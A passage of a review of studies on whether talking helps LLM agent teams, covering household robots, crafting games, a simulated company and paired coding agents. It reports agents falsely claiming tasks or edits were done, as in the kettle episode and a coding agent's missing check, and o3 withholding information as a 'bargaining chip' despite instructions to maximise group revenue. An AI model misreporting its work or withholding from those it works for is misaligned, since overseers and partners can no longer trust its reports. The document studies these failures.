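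Success falls with every increase in the number of messages, which suggests that each message does some harm, but the fall isn't proportional. The first four messages or so come with a loss of 18 points, and the next fifteen with a further 14. If every message did as much harm as the first four, free messaging would have left the robots with a success rate of about 8%. Either later messages do less harm, or having a channel at all matters more than how much the robots use it.

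The effect of encouraging the robots to talk is hard to assess under paid messaging because they sent only 0.4 more messages per episode, and the fall in success was just three episodes out of 51.

Pairs that failed also completed almost none of their task on average with free and encouraged messaging, compared with about 40% when messages used up steps. In one free-messaging episode that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe, the robots had to take a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put them all on a chair in the dining room. The silent pair completed 83% of the task. The talking pair sent 34 messages, completed none of the task and ran out of steps, even though its messages used none. Its trouble began at step 1, when one robot reported that it had already moved the kettle.

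### What else changed along with the price

The test did not isolate the cost of a message, because making messages free also changed the format of the model's answers. A model that has to produce a thought, a message and an action together may choose worse actions.

The format of an agent's answers can matter a lot, even for a recent model. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots that deal with people in everyday household situations, GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 46.2% with a minimal interface and 67.0% with an improved set of tools. With the minimal interface, the model often wrote the robot's reply as plain text instead of using the tool for speaking, or used no tool at all. Sonnet may have had similar trouble with the three-part form, which could be tested by giving silent robots the same form and discarding their messages.

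Free messaging may also have changed how messages are delivered. Under paid messaging, the robots have a tool for reading messages, which free messaging replaces with automatic delivery. But Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also say that, in general, messages sent through the channel appear in the partner's prompt at its next planning turn, so it is unclear whether robots under paid messaging ever missed a message because they didn't ask for it.

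A bigger problem is that the paper gives two accounts of the instructions. According to its description of the experiment, robots with ordinary free messaging were told to write sparingly, as were those with ordinary paid messaging. According to the caption of the results table, the instructions for free messaging encouraged messages by presenting them as a normal part of every turn. If the caption is right, free messaging should be compared with paid messaging that was also encouraged, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 6, which is three episodes. Free messaging might then be no worse than paid messaging. It would still do far worse than silence, so the case against lost turns as the explanation holds under either account.

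That case covers only Sonnet. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say they also ran free messaging with Haiku and Mistral Large, but their tables give only the results for paid messaging with those models. The missing results matter most for Haiku, whose failures looked different from Sonnet's.

### Does a longer prompt distract the robots?

Even a free message takes up room in the prompt. Each message lengthens the record of what the robot has thought and done, so the model has to search more text for the facts relevant to its next action.

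*LUDIUS* offers some evidence that a long record can lower success. After improving the tools, it compared a model that read the full text of every earlier scene with one that retrieved stored memories. Retrieval raised average success from 67.0% to 77.4%. Success rose in two of the three simulated households but fell slightly in the third, from 78.7% to 75.3%. Full scenes are much longer than the household robots' messages, which are mostly one to three sentences. Nineteen such messages would add a few hundred words to a prompt that already describes the house and lists the robot's earlier actions. Length alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a 30-point loss, although even a short message can distract if it is about the wrong thing.

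*PARLEY* (2026) found a strong link between long conversations and failure. It had pairs of GPT-4o agents solve puzzles in which each agent had different information, and they succeeded in 60.5% of 400 conversations. Only 37% of the conversations still going at turn 12 ended in success, as did 19% of those still going at turn 20. But we would expect this link even if length did no harm, because a conversation may run long when the task is hard or when the agents have already misunderstood each other. For example, successful pairs typically needed 5 turns to compare two scenes but 19 turns when one agent had to guide the other across a map, and the map task also had a lower success rate (55% against 80%).

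The household comparison is better in this respect, since Dongre and Hakkani-Tür set the rules that led to more or fewer messages. It still can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content. Adding irrelevant text of the same length as the messages to a silent robot's prompt would do that.

### Interruptions

Messages can also interrupt a robot's work. In the household study, a robot replans whenever a message arrives, so the humanoid might set off for the bedroom, get a message from its partner and change its plan halfway. When sending a message doesn't use up a turn, the receiver is probably interrupted more, because more messages arrive. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't report how often a message made a robot abandon what it was doing.

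Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that talking can lower task success even without such interruptions. Besides their own trained agents, they tested silent pairs and three existing designs for talking pairs on their version of PARTNR. One design, adapted from RoCo, allowed three rounds of discussion, only at the start. CoELA agents drafted a message at every planning turn and decided whether to send it. CommPARTNR made talking one of the available actions, much like paid messaging.

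| Set-up | Llama 3.1 70B, success | Llama 3.1 70B, steps | Qwen 3 14B, success | Qwen 3 14B, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 73% | 3,295 | 64% | 2,563 |
| RoCo (opening discussion only) | 66% | 2,408 | 69% | 2,492 |
| CoELA | 65% | 2,572 | 62% | 3,137 |
| CommPARTNR | 70% | 3,158 | 70% | 3,519 |

With Llama, every kind of talk lowered success, including the opening discussion, which can't interrupt later work. The talking pairs also used fewer steps on average than the silent ones, whereas we would expect them to use more if talking had left them short of steps. They may have stopped before the work was done. The silent Llama figures match those of Chang and colleagues exactly, so Zhou and colleagues may have taken them from that earlier study, and differences between the two studies could account for some of the gap in success.

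Qwen pairs did better with two of the three designs, so some models gain enough from a channel to outweigh any drawbacks.

### When the clock keeps running

Interruptions do more harm when time passes while the agents think. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game where teams of three or six agents gather wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds and make the tools they need to do so. The game moves forward one step only when every agent has a plan. When an agent receives a message, it stops and decides whether to resume its plan or write a new one, while the others wait. An episode ends when the team reaches a limit on either steps or real time.

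Some teams were silent. Some had a leader who sent instructions and waited for replies, and others formed a chain in which the agents spoke one after another before acting. The table gives average scores over five runs, with the number of steps completed in brackets.

| Team | Silent | Leader | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 agents | 809 (100) | 267 (68) | 182 (54) |
| Six GPT-5.4 agents | 691 (68) | 230 (46) | 35 (21) |
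| Three GPT-5.4-mini agents | 147 (117) | 39 (88) | 29 (62) |
| Six GPT-5.4-mini agents | 87 (82) | 142 (63) | 27 (23) |
| Three Llama 4 Scout agents | 30 (63) | 24 (59) | 18 (29) |
| Six Llama 4 Scout agents | 33 (53) | 51 (50) | 20 (14) |

Talking reduced the number of completed steps in every case. The chain of six GPT-5.4 agents completed fewer than a third as many steps as the silent team, and its score was 5% of the silent team's.

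Lost steps may not fully explain the lower score. With a leader, three GPT-5.4 agents lost a third of their steps but two thirds of their score. However, cutting off the last third of an episode could easily remove more than a third of the points, because the most valuable resources come last. A diamond is worth 80 points and a piece of wood 1, and an agent can't collect a diamond without first making an iron pickaxe.

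As in the household study, the talking teams made fewer mistakes of one kind but achieved less. GPT-5.4 agents in teams of three were less likely to try to collect something without the necessary tools when they had a leader, and even less likely when they were in a chain.

A leader did raise the score in teams of six weaker agents. Llama 4 Scout's gain is large compared with the variation between runs, but GPT-5.4-mini's is small enough that it could be luck. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 agents already planned well by themselves, so coordination took time and helped them little. The results of their second game, in which agents push heavy blocks together, don't fit that explanation. A leader raised the score of six GPT-5.4 agents from 1 to 6 and lowered that of six GPT-5.4-mini agents from 3 to 0. These results appear to come from single runs, so they are weak evidence.

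Lost time can't explain the household robots' lower task success, because their limit counts steps in the simulator and thinking uses no steps. They could still have lost work to interruptions. Holding each message until the receiving robot had finished its current action would show how much work they lost this way.

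## Do false, empty or withheld messages explain the loss?

False messages ruined some of the household robots' episodes, but nobody has shown that they caused most of the lost success. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür argue that accurate messages would have given the two robots a shared understanding of the house, but that the robots lost this benefit by mentioning too many objects that neither had seen.

False messages are a more promising explanation than empty or withheld ones, because a false message can leave the team worse off than silence. An agent that can talk but passes on nothing useful should do about as well as one that can't talk, unless its messages get in the way or its partner relies on hearing from it.

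### Measuring whether messages bring beliefs together

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür keep two lists for each robot. The observation set contains every room, piece of furniture and object that the robot has seen. The belief set contains all of that plus everything its partner's messages have mentioned. To compare the two robots, they use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This gives three measures:

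- observation overlap = items both robots have seen / items at least one robot has seen
- belief overlap = the same fraction, calculated from the belief sets
- alignment gap = belief overlap − observation overlap

Suppose the four-legged robot has seen a cup, a plate, a kettle and a lamp, and the humanoid has seen the cup, the plate and a book. They have seen two of the five objects in common, so their observation overlap is 0.40. If the four-legged robot mentions the kettle, the humanoid adds it to its belief set. The belief sets now share three of the five objects (0.60), and the alignment gap is +0.20.

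If the four-legged robot instead mentions a vase that neither robot has seen (an ungrounded reference), the humanoid adds the vase to its belief set but the four-legged robot does not. The belief sets then share two of six objects (0.33), and the gap is −0.07.

The table gives Sonnet's averages at the end of an episode. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't give these measures for Haiku, whose task success fell the most, or for Mistral Large.

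| Set-up | Observation overlap | Belief overlap | Alignment gap | Gap without ungrounded references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
| Paid, encouraged | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| Free | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.07 | +0.12 |

(The −0.07 in the last row looks like an error, since the two overlaps in that row differ by 0.12.)

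Messages lowered the overlap in every talking team, but they would have raised it if only grounded references counted. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that the failure is "content-driven rather than channel-driven". With paid messaging, the gap was positive early in an episode and became negative as ungrounded references accumulated.

The silent pairs had the highest belief overlap, though, at 0.92, because both robots learned nearly the same things by walking around the same house. Ungrounded references account for only part of the difference. Without them, overlap would have been 0.86 (0.67 + 0.19) with paid messaging and 0.71 with free messaging.

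The talking robots' observations may have overlapped less because the robots divided up the search, which a communication channel is meant to help them do. They may also have stopped sooner and so explored less, in which case the low overlap would be a result of the failure, not its cause.

### Two thirds of the references were ungrounded

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür sorted the references in the messages by which robot had seen the object at the time.

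| Who had seen the object | Paid messaging | Free messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| Only the sender | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
| Only the receiver | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither (ungrounded) | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |
| Total | 511 | 375 |

The second row is the basis for information novelty, the share of a message's references that are to things the sender has seen and the receiver has not. A message about the kettle and the cup in the invented example would score 1/2. Across all messages, only 12% of references were new in this sense with paid messaging, and 8% with free messaging.

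The 66% includes references to real objects that the robots haven't found yet, so it isn't the share of false statements. If the task is to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food, a sensible first message is a plan that mentions both, perhaps before either robot has found either one. Those references count as ungrounded even though both objects exist. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe the category as "hallucinated or forecasted", but they don't report how many references are of each kind. Taken literally, their definition of a reference covers only things that really are in the house. Even in the episode where talking helped the robots complete the toy pineapple task, half the references in one truthful message count as ungrounded.

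Some of these references may still have caused trouble. The program that counts them looks for exact simulator names, such as "picture_frame_0". The instructions are in ordinary English, so a robot that uses such a name before anyone has found the object is presumably guessing it. A wrong guess could send its partner looking for an object that doesn't exist.

The program also misses references in ordinary English, such as "the lamp". When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had GPT-4.1-mini read 60 messages, it found 206 references where the program had found 63. The program had caught 73% of the references under paid messaging but only 15% under free messaging, where the robots mostly wrote in plain English. GPT-4.1-mini classed 82% of all the references as ungrounded. But Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the extra ones under free messaging to objects the robots expected from the instructions, so this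 doesn't show that the robots invented more things.

### Why the alignment gap is weak evidence

Among the teams that talked, success fell as beliefs became better aligned, the opposite of what we would expect if poor alignment caused the failures. Belief overlap rose from 0.51 to 0.57, 0.61 and 0.63 across the four set-ups in the table, while success fell at every step, from 53% to 39%. Free messaging also had a smaller alignment gap than paid messaging, but a lower success rate.

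The gap may have been smaller under free messaging than under paid messaging partly because the program missed the plain-English references. If it had caught them, the gap under free messaging might have been as large or larger. That would remove evidence against the explanation without adding any for it.

A bigger problem is how the formula treats the sender. When the four-legged robot writes "I'll look for the vase", the formula adds the vase to the humanoid's beliefs but not to the four-legged robot's. If the vase comes from the instructions, both robots expect to find one. Adding it to both belief sets would give an overlap of 3/6, or 0.50, and an alignment gap of +0.10 instead of −0.07. So whether an ungrounded reference counts as reducing alignment depends on whether the formula also adds it to the sender's beliefs.

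The formula also doesn't depend on what a message claims about an object. "The kettle is on the counter" and "The kettle isn't on the counter" both count as references to the kettle. If both robots have seen the kettle, a false report that one of them has moved it counts as common ground. Two robots can therefore score well while agreeing on something false. They can also score badly but still finish the task if they divide the house sensibly between them.

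The figures without ungrounded references come from recalculating the overlap after the episodes ended, when the robots had already read and acted on the messages containing them. The robots never ran with those references removed, so the recalculation can't show that success would have been higher.

### Empty and repetitive messages

A message can be true but useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a machine needs and another knows which one has arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can correctly report a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. The agents would learn nothing from exchanging these estimates, but they could find out whether the connectors match by naming them.

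To test whether the household robots chose informative things to mention, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür use a measure called belief-sensitive messaging. It is the share of the sender's references that are new to the partner, minus the share of everything the sender has seen that is new to the partner. In the kettle example, the kettle and the lamp are new to the humanoid, and they make up half of what the four-legged robot has seen. A message that mentions only the kettle scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and one that mentions only the cup scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A sender that picked at random from what it had seen would average zero.

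The robots scored −0.085 with paid messaging and −0.232 with free messaging, so they mentioned new things less often than chance. But the published formula also gives −0.5 to a message about an unseen vase, so the low scores could partly reflect mentions of unseen objects rather than a habit of repeating what both robots knew.

With paid messaging, messages about plans had the lowest score, −0.155. Two robots deciding who fetches which cup have to talk about cups they both know about, so the low score isn't necessarily a fault.

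Status reports changed more when messages no longer used up a turn. Their score fell from about zero to −0.194, and in the logs, robots repeatedly sent nearly the same update. They also sent runs of almost identical messages about being stuck, which didn't happen when each message took a turn. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür suggest that having to give up a turn had discouraged repetition.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* found similar messages among programming agents. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, 45% of replies were useless, such as congratulations to a colleague or repeated announcements that the agent was idle. In another run, a Claude agent sent "Still blocked on task-5" in 13 consecutive rounds. These agents tended to write too much when the order of the work left some of them with nothing to do.

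The household robots, too, may have repeated themselves because they were stuck, which would make the repetition a symptom of failure. But the repetition could also have distracted or interrupted the partner.

### How a false report about a kettle spread

Episode 315, the free-messaging episode with the kettle, the lamp and the backpack, is the clearest case of a false message hurting performance. Each object had to go to the entryway and later to a chair. The silent pair completed 83% of the task, while the talking pair completed none of it.

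At step 1, the four-legged robot reported that the kettle was already in the entryway, but it can't have moved the kettle there in that time. In the same step, the humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle in the kitchen, but one step later it confirmed that the first phase was complete. Meanwhile, the four-legged robot wrote that it had been unable to move the kettle because it didn't know the kettle's exact name or location. This was true and contradicted its earlier report.

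The team could have recovered at this point, but at step 3 the humanoid "corrected" its partner by saying that the kettle was already in place. The four-legged robot accepted this as confirmation at step 5, though the humanoid was only repeating its partner's original mistake.

By step 8, both robots had reported that they couldn't find the lamp and suggested moving on. The humanoid wrote that it had explored every room, which was hardly possible in eight steps. At step 12, the four-legged robot proposed skipping to the final phase, then announced that it would move the kettle from the entryway to a chair. The humanoid reported collecting the kettle at step 405 and putting it on the chair at step 764, but neither had happened.

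Dongre and Hakkani-Tür comment that the simulated house never contained an electric kettle. That seems inconsistent with the silent pair's score of 83%. Three objects with two destinations each probably make six parts, and 83% is five of the six. Without a kettle, a team could complete at most four. So the kettle was probably real, and the false part was the claim that someone had moved it.

The form of the messages may have contributed. When a model chooses an action and writes a free-form message about it in the same answer, it writes the message before the action's result is available. "Phase 1 complete" may have started as a report on an action the robot had not yet attempted. Allowing reports only on finished actions would prevent this kind of error.

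The episode also shows the limits of the alignment measures. The counting program missed the episode's references because they were mostly in plain English, so the study's most vivid example of a false message contributed little to the figures meant to explain the loss.

### Stopping before the work is done

False reports can also end an episode too early. In several episodes with paid messaging, one robot reported that a phase was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with the task unfinished. Silent robots given the same episodes kept working and completed the remaining parts.

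This fits the results for Sonnet with paid messaging, where the team in a typical loss seemed to do most of the job and then stop or get stuck. It also illustrates the idea that duplicated work acts as insurance. When a robot wrongly decides that the task is finished, its partner carries on unless the robot announces its decision and the partner believes it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't say how many episodes "several" means, but it could be a large part of Sonnet's net loss, which was probably nine episodes.

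An agent can make this mistake without a partner. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report a task as complete when it isn't. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, such reports accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly declare when they are done. False reports were more common on easier tasks, because agents declared success after only a brief look around.

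A partner doesn't necessarily catch the mistake either. In one *PARLEY* puzzle, two agents had to make their grids match. The checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents said the grids were identical and blamed an error in the tool.

Studies differ on how often false reports of completion ruin a team's work. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 96 simulated household tasks in which agents see images of their surroundings. Each task has a parallel version, where every agent can enter every room, and a sequential version, where each agent has its own part of the home and has to hand objects over to the others. Before each action, an agent can send one message to the whole team.

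An agent falsely announced that the task was complete in only 1.0% to 1.5% of episodes. None of those episodes succeeded, compared with 73.7% of the other parallel episodes and 40.9% of the other sequential ones. Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the false announcements. But some of the teams might have failed anyway, and a team that wrongly believes it has finished will fail.

Even if all these teams would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, the false announcements would have lowered overall success by about one percentage point (1.5% of 73.7 is 1.1). Sonnet's household teams lost almost 18 points. False reports of completion would have to be many times more common than in Liu and colleagues' study to explain most of that loss.

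False messages may explain the loss, because the household robots had less information to check a report against. Liu and colleagues' agents received an update on the team's progress before they wrote a message and again before they acted, so an agent that read "The task is complete" could compare the message with the list of remaining goals. The household robots had only their own maps and records. Liu and colleagues, who found that talking raised success, also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4.

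A mistake about a single object can also make a team fail. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent announced that it had found the wineglass, but picked up a bowl by mistake and put it on the kitchen table. Two teammates read the message and turned to the plate and the water glass. Nobody looked for the wineglass again, so that part of the task was never done and the team failed. Without the message, another agent might have kept looking.

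### Would the teams have succeeded without the false messages?

The household study doesn't show whether these messages cause failure, because it never compares the same situation with and without a particular message. Teams that talked often made ungrounded references, repeated themselves and gave false confirmations, and they failed more often than teams that didn't talk. But a pair that can't find a lamp will probably write more about it, and will probably fail whatever it writes.

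In Liu and colleagues' data, agents usually send a correction after someone has picked up the wrong object, so comparing teams that send corrections with teams that don't can make corrections look harmful. On parallel tasks, teams that sent them succeeded 67.3% of the time, against 74.1% for teams that didn't. Among episodes with at least one such mistake, and after adjusting for the number of mistakes, corrections were associated with a success rate 2.4 percentage points higher. On sequential tasks, the difference changed from 11.3 points lower to 11.8 points higher.

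In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that the household study lacks. They gave an agent the same question and evidence with either no message, the message another agent had actually written, or a message with the opposite conclusion. Only the message changed, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from it.

An incorrect message changed the agent's answer in up to 32% of the cases where it would have been right without a message. Messages often helped when the agent would have been wrong. Removing unreliable messages recovered part of the lost accuracy, which is direct evidence that false content can lower a team's performance. The results also suggest that messages are less likely to help, and more likely to hurt, an agent that is usually right by itself.

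These agents answered questions, though, and received a message only once. The household robots exchange messages over hundreds or thousands of steps, so an error has more chances to spread, as it did with the kettle, and to be noticed. Gong and colleagues' method would also work for the robots. A researcher could stop an episode just before a message arrives, then continue it once with the message, once without it and once with a corrected version.

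### Agents that keep useful information to themselves

Agents can also fail to send something their partner needs. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found that some capable models do this even when sharing puts them at no disadvantage.

In the experiment, ten copies of a model work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with ten of the 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like, and a sender keeps its own copy. A completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but every agent has instructions to maximise the whole group's revenue.

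An agent's best policy is simply to request everything it needs, send everything others request and submit a task as soon as it has all four pieces. A program that follows this policy completes 204 tasks. Of the eight models, all released in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 161. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, a third as many as the weaker o3-mini.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sends all the necessary requests, and the agents decide whether to answer them. In the other, the agents write their own requests, and software answers each one truthfully. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the program's 204. The last two columns are for the version with automated requests.

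| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 62% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 65% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 96% | 96% |

The first three models did almost perfectly when software answered the requests, so they knew how to ask for information and submit tasks. They did badly when they had to answer requests themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withhold information even though they gain nothing by doing so.

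The case that withholding explains the loss is strongest for o3. The agents wrote down private thoughts before acting, and 39% of o3's explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining. It wrote that one piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The share was 8% for GPT-5-mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The figure for o3-mini was only 0.1%, however. That model also answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated, and its answers dropped off only when the software began sending every possible request. It seems more likely that the model couldn't keep up with the requests than that it was withholding answers.

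For o3 too, withholding explains only part of the loss. With requests automated, it submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces. Submitting the rest would have raised its total from 31 to about 73, still only 36% of the program's score. Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 tasks. But the share of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of tasks it submitted once it had all the pieces rose from 45% to 77%. The bonus seems to have made o3 more active in general as well as more willing to share.

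None of this shows that withholding could make a team do worse than a silent one. Yadav and colleagues didn't test silent teams. In their set-up, an agent has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of starting with all four pieces for a given task, so a silent team would complete almost nothing and any sharing would improve on that.

The household robots can finish tasks without messages, but withholding information could still hurt them if they relied on each other. For example, the four-legged robot might offer to search the bedroom, so the humanoid stays out. If the four-legged robot then finds the lamp and doesn't mention it, the humanoid may never learn where it is. If the robots couldn't talk, the humanoid would have searched the bedroom itself. The talking robots saw less in common than the silent ones, and few of their references told the partner anything new, as we would expect if this happened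 often. But Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't report how often a robot skipped a room because its partner had promised to search it.

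## Why do coding agents that talk clash less but fail about as often?

Coding agents show a milder form of the tradeoff in the household study. When two agents add features to the same program, messages reduce clashing edits with most models, but the finished program works about as often as without messages. This is partly because software can repair many of the clashes that messages prevent, and partly because agents often don't act on what their partner has told them.

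### Two agents, two features, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gives pairs of agents 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each agent adds one feature to its own copy of the project and can't see its partner's feature or code. When both finish, software merges their edits and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes all the tests.

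Merging is easy when the agents have changed different parts of a file. If they have changed the same lines in different ways, the software cannot combine the versions automatically and reports a merge conflict. The features are compatible: the researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features and checked that it passes every test. But in 77% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two separate features conflict, so even two competent programmers who ignored each other would often write conflicting changes.

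A single GPT-5 agent that wrote both features succeeded in about 48% of tasks. Two GPT-5 agents that wrote one feature each and could talk succeeded in 28%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 47% and 26%. Splitting the work clearly lowers success but, as with CoELA, comparing a team with one agent doesn't show the effect of talking, so Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs with the message tool switched off.

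### What changed when the agents could talk

Talking significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, all except Qwen3-Coder. It did not significantly change success for any of them.

The table gives success rates after an ordinary merge and again after two attempts at repair. In the first attempt, software keeps both agents' lines wherever they clash. In the second, a small language model tries to fix any remaining problems.

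| Model | Silent, ordinary merge | Talking, ordinary merge | Silent, after repairs | Talking, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

With an ordinary merge, talking helped the two strongest models. GPT-5's success rose by 6.5 points, or about 43 tasks. Repair software then removed the advantage, because it doubled the silent teams' success but added only 7.5 points to the talking teams'. Messages and repair software seem to fix many of the same problems. For example, if two agents insert different lines at the same place, keeping both is often right, and the agents don't need to discuss it.

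So for teams without repair software, talking may be more useful than the final scores suggest. MiniMax-M2 is a partial exception. Its teams that talked had fewer conflicts but did slightly worse even with an ordinary merge, though that difference could easily be chance.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. This probably didn't hurt their performance much, since Khatua and colleagues found that raising the limit of 100 actions did not improve results.

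### Agreeing where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues argue instead that the agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines but neglected to agree on what the code should do. Agents need the first kind of agreement to avoid merge conflicts, but they need both to produce a working program, so fewer conflicts didn't lead to more success.

In one task, two agents had to extend a function in Jinja, a Python tool for generating text such as web pages. The function groups items in a list, for instance users by city. One agent had to add an option called "case_sensitive", off by default, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines of code.

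The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The second agent added both options to its own copy to avoid a conflict. It then wrongly reported that "case_sensitive" was on by default. Its partner didn't correct the mistake, and the team failed.

This case doesn't fit the distinction perfectly, because the first agent had mentioned the correct default and its partner could have got it right. The agents failed partly because they didn't discuss what to build, and partly because the partner didn't use what the first agent had told it.

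The instructions may also have encouraged the agents to focus on line numbers. Each agent was told to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line ranges, coordinate line by line, and share its approach early so that the agents could divide up the lines. The agents were not told to agree on default values or on how the features should behave. It would be worth repeating the experiment with instructions to do so.

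### Ignored plans and broken promises

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination failed. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as though it hadn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do something it had promised. Only 26% resulted from poor communication, such as a question that received no answer.

In one task with two new data types, an agent ignored its partner's plan. The partner had warned that there would be a merge conflict if both agents added its type, but the agent replied that it would add the complete section, including that type. The agent's version had a mistake in the pattern for recognising valid values. The merged program kept that version, and the tests failed.

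Broken promises can be hard to notice. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't have verified the report, because each agent sees only its own copy of the code.

A merge without conflicts can also produce a broken program. In one run, an agent rewrote a class (a block of related code) in the region where its partner had added functions. The merge software reported no conflicts, but the partner's functions were gone.

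These percentages are rough because they come from only 50 runs. The true share of ignored plans could plausibly be from 29% to 56%, and the share of poor communication from 16% to 40%, so the order of the causes isn't certain. The three shares also add up to 100%, which leaves out ordinary coding mistakes. Even a single GPT-5 agent fails about half the tasks, so such mistakes must cause many of the teams' failures too. The percentages are best read as a breakdown of the failures that involved coordination.

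Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may make agents reluctant to rely on a partner's reports. A model that deals with users learns to look for evidence and be careful with claims it can't check. An agent whose partner says "I added the handler at line 50" can't check this, so it may carry on as if the handler didn't exist. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. It also wouldn't explain why agents sometimes trust false reports, as the household robots did with the kettle.

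### A harder test with newer models

The models in *CooperBench* date from 2025. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, on ParallACT, a set of 155 task pairs. As in *CooperBench*, two agents each receive one requirement, and the merged program must satisfy both.

In 85 of the pairs, which Mediratta and colleagues call contradictory, both requirements need changes to the same code. One pair concerns a function in the automation tool Ansible that checks whether a name is valid. The first requirement is to replace the function's rules so that it rejects characters such as "ř". The second is to add an option to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar". A short function can do both, but two solutions written separately can't be combined just by placing them side by side.

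The other 70 pairs are complementary. In one pair, the first agent must make a security scanner recognise a type of network switch, and the second must make the scanner choose the right software label for each device it recognises. Their edits can merge without a conflict, but the program works only if the second agent's code looks for the exact name that the first agent's code produces.

Mediratta and colleagues checked that an ordinary merge of the two reference solutions fails on every contradictory pair. This makes it harder for merge software to make up for a lack of coordination between the agents. But they used the same repair model as *CooperBench* and counted a run as a success if any of three merging methods worked.

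The table shows success rates for Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. It also gives averages for six combinations of open-weight model and coding program, which ran on all 155 pairs. The Opus columns aren't directly comparable with the others because the sets of tasks differ.

| Set-up | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
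|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Aware of each other, silent | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Free-form messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Messages plus the partner's requirement | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| One agent after the other, silent | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |

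On both kinds of task, a single Opus 4.8 agent given both requirements did significantly better than two that didn't know about each other. Telling the two agents about each other made no significant difference. Giving free-form messages or checkpoints to silent agents that already knew about each other made no significant difference either.

These agents exchanged messages through a shared file. In another version, each agent had its own inbox. With inboxes and checkpoints, Opus agents succeeded on 32% of contradictory tasks, significantly more than unaware agents (p = 0.04). But giving agents a channel also reveals that they have a partner, so aware, silent agents are a fairer comparison. The agents with inboxes succeeded on three more of the 50 tasks than the aware, silent agents, a difference too small to be significant even if they succeeded on every task the silent agents did.

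The open-weight models benefited slightly more from talking. Free-form messages raised their average success by 5 points on contradictory tasks and 8 points on complementary ones, compared with aware, silent agents. Both gains were significant when Mediratta and colleagues pooled all six combinations, but few combinations showed a significant gain individually. The pooled test counts the same task in six combinations as six separate results, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

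Free-form messages also raised the weighted number of tokens that the agents read and wrote. For Opus, the increase was 25% on contradictory tasks and 18% on complementary ones. For the open-weight models, the increases were 32% and 15%.

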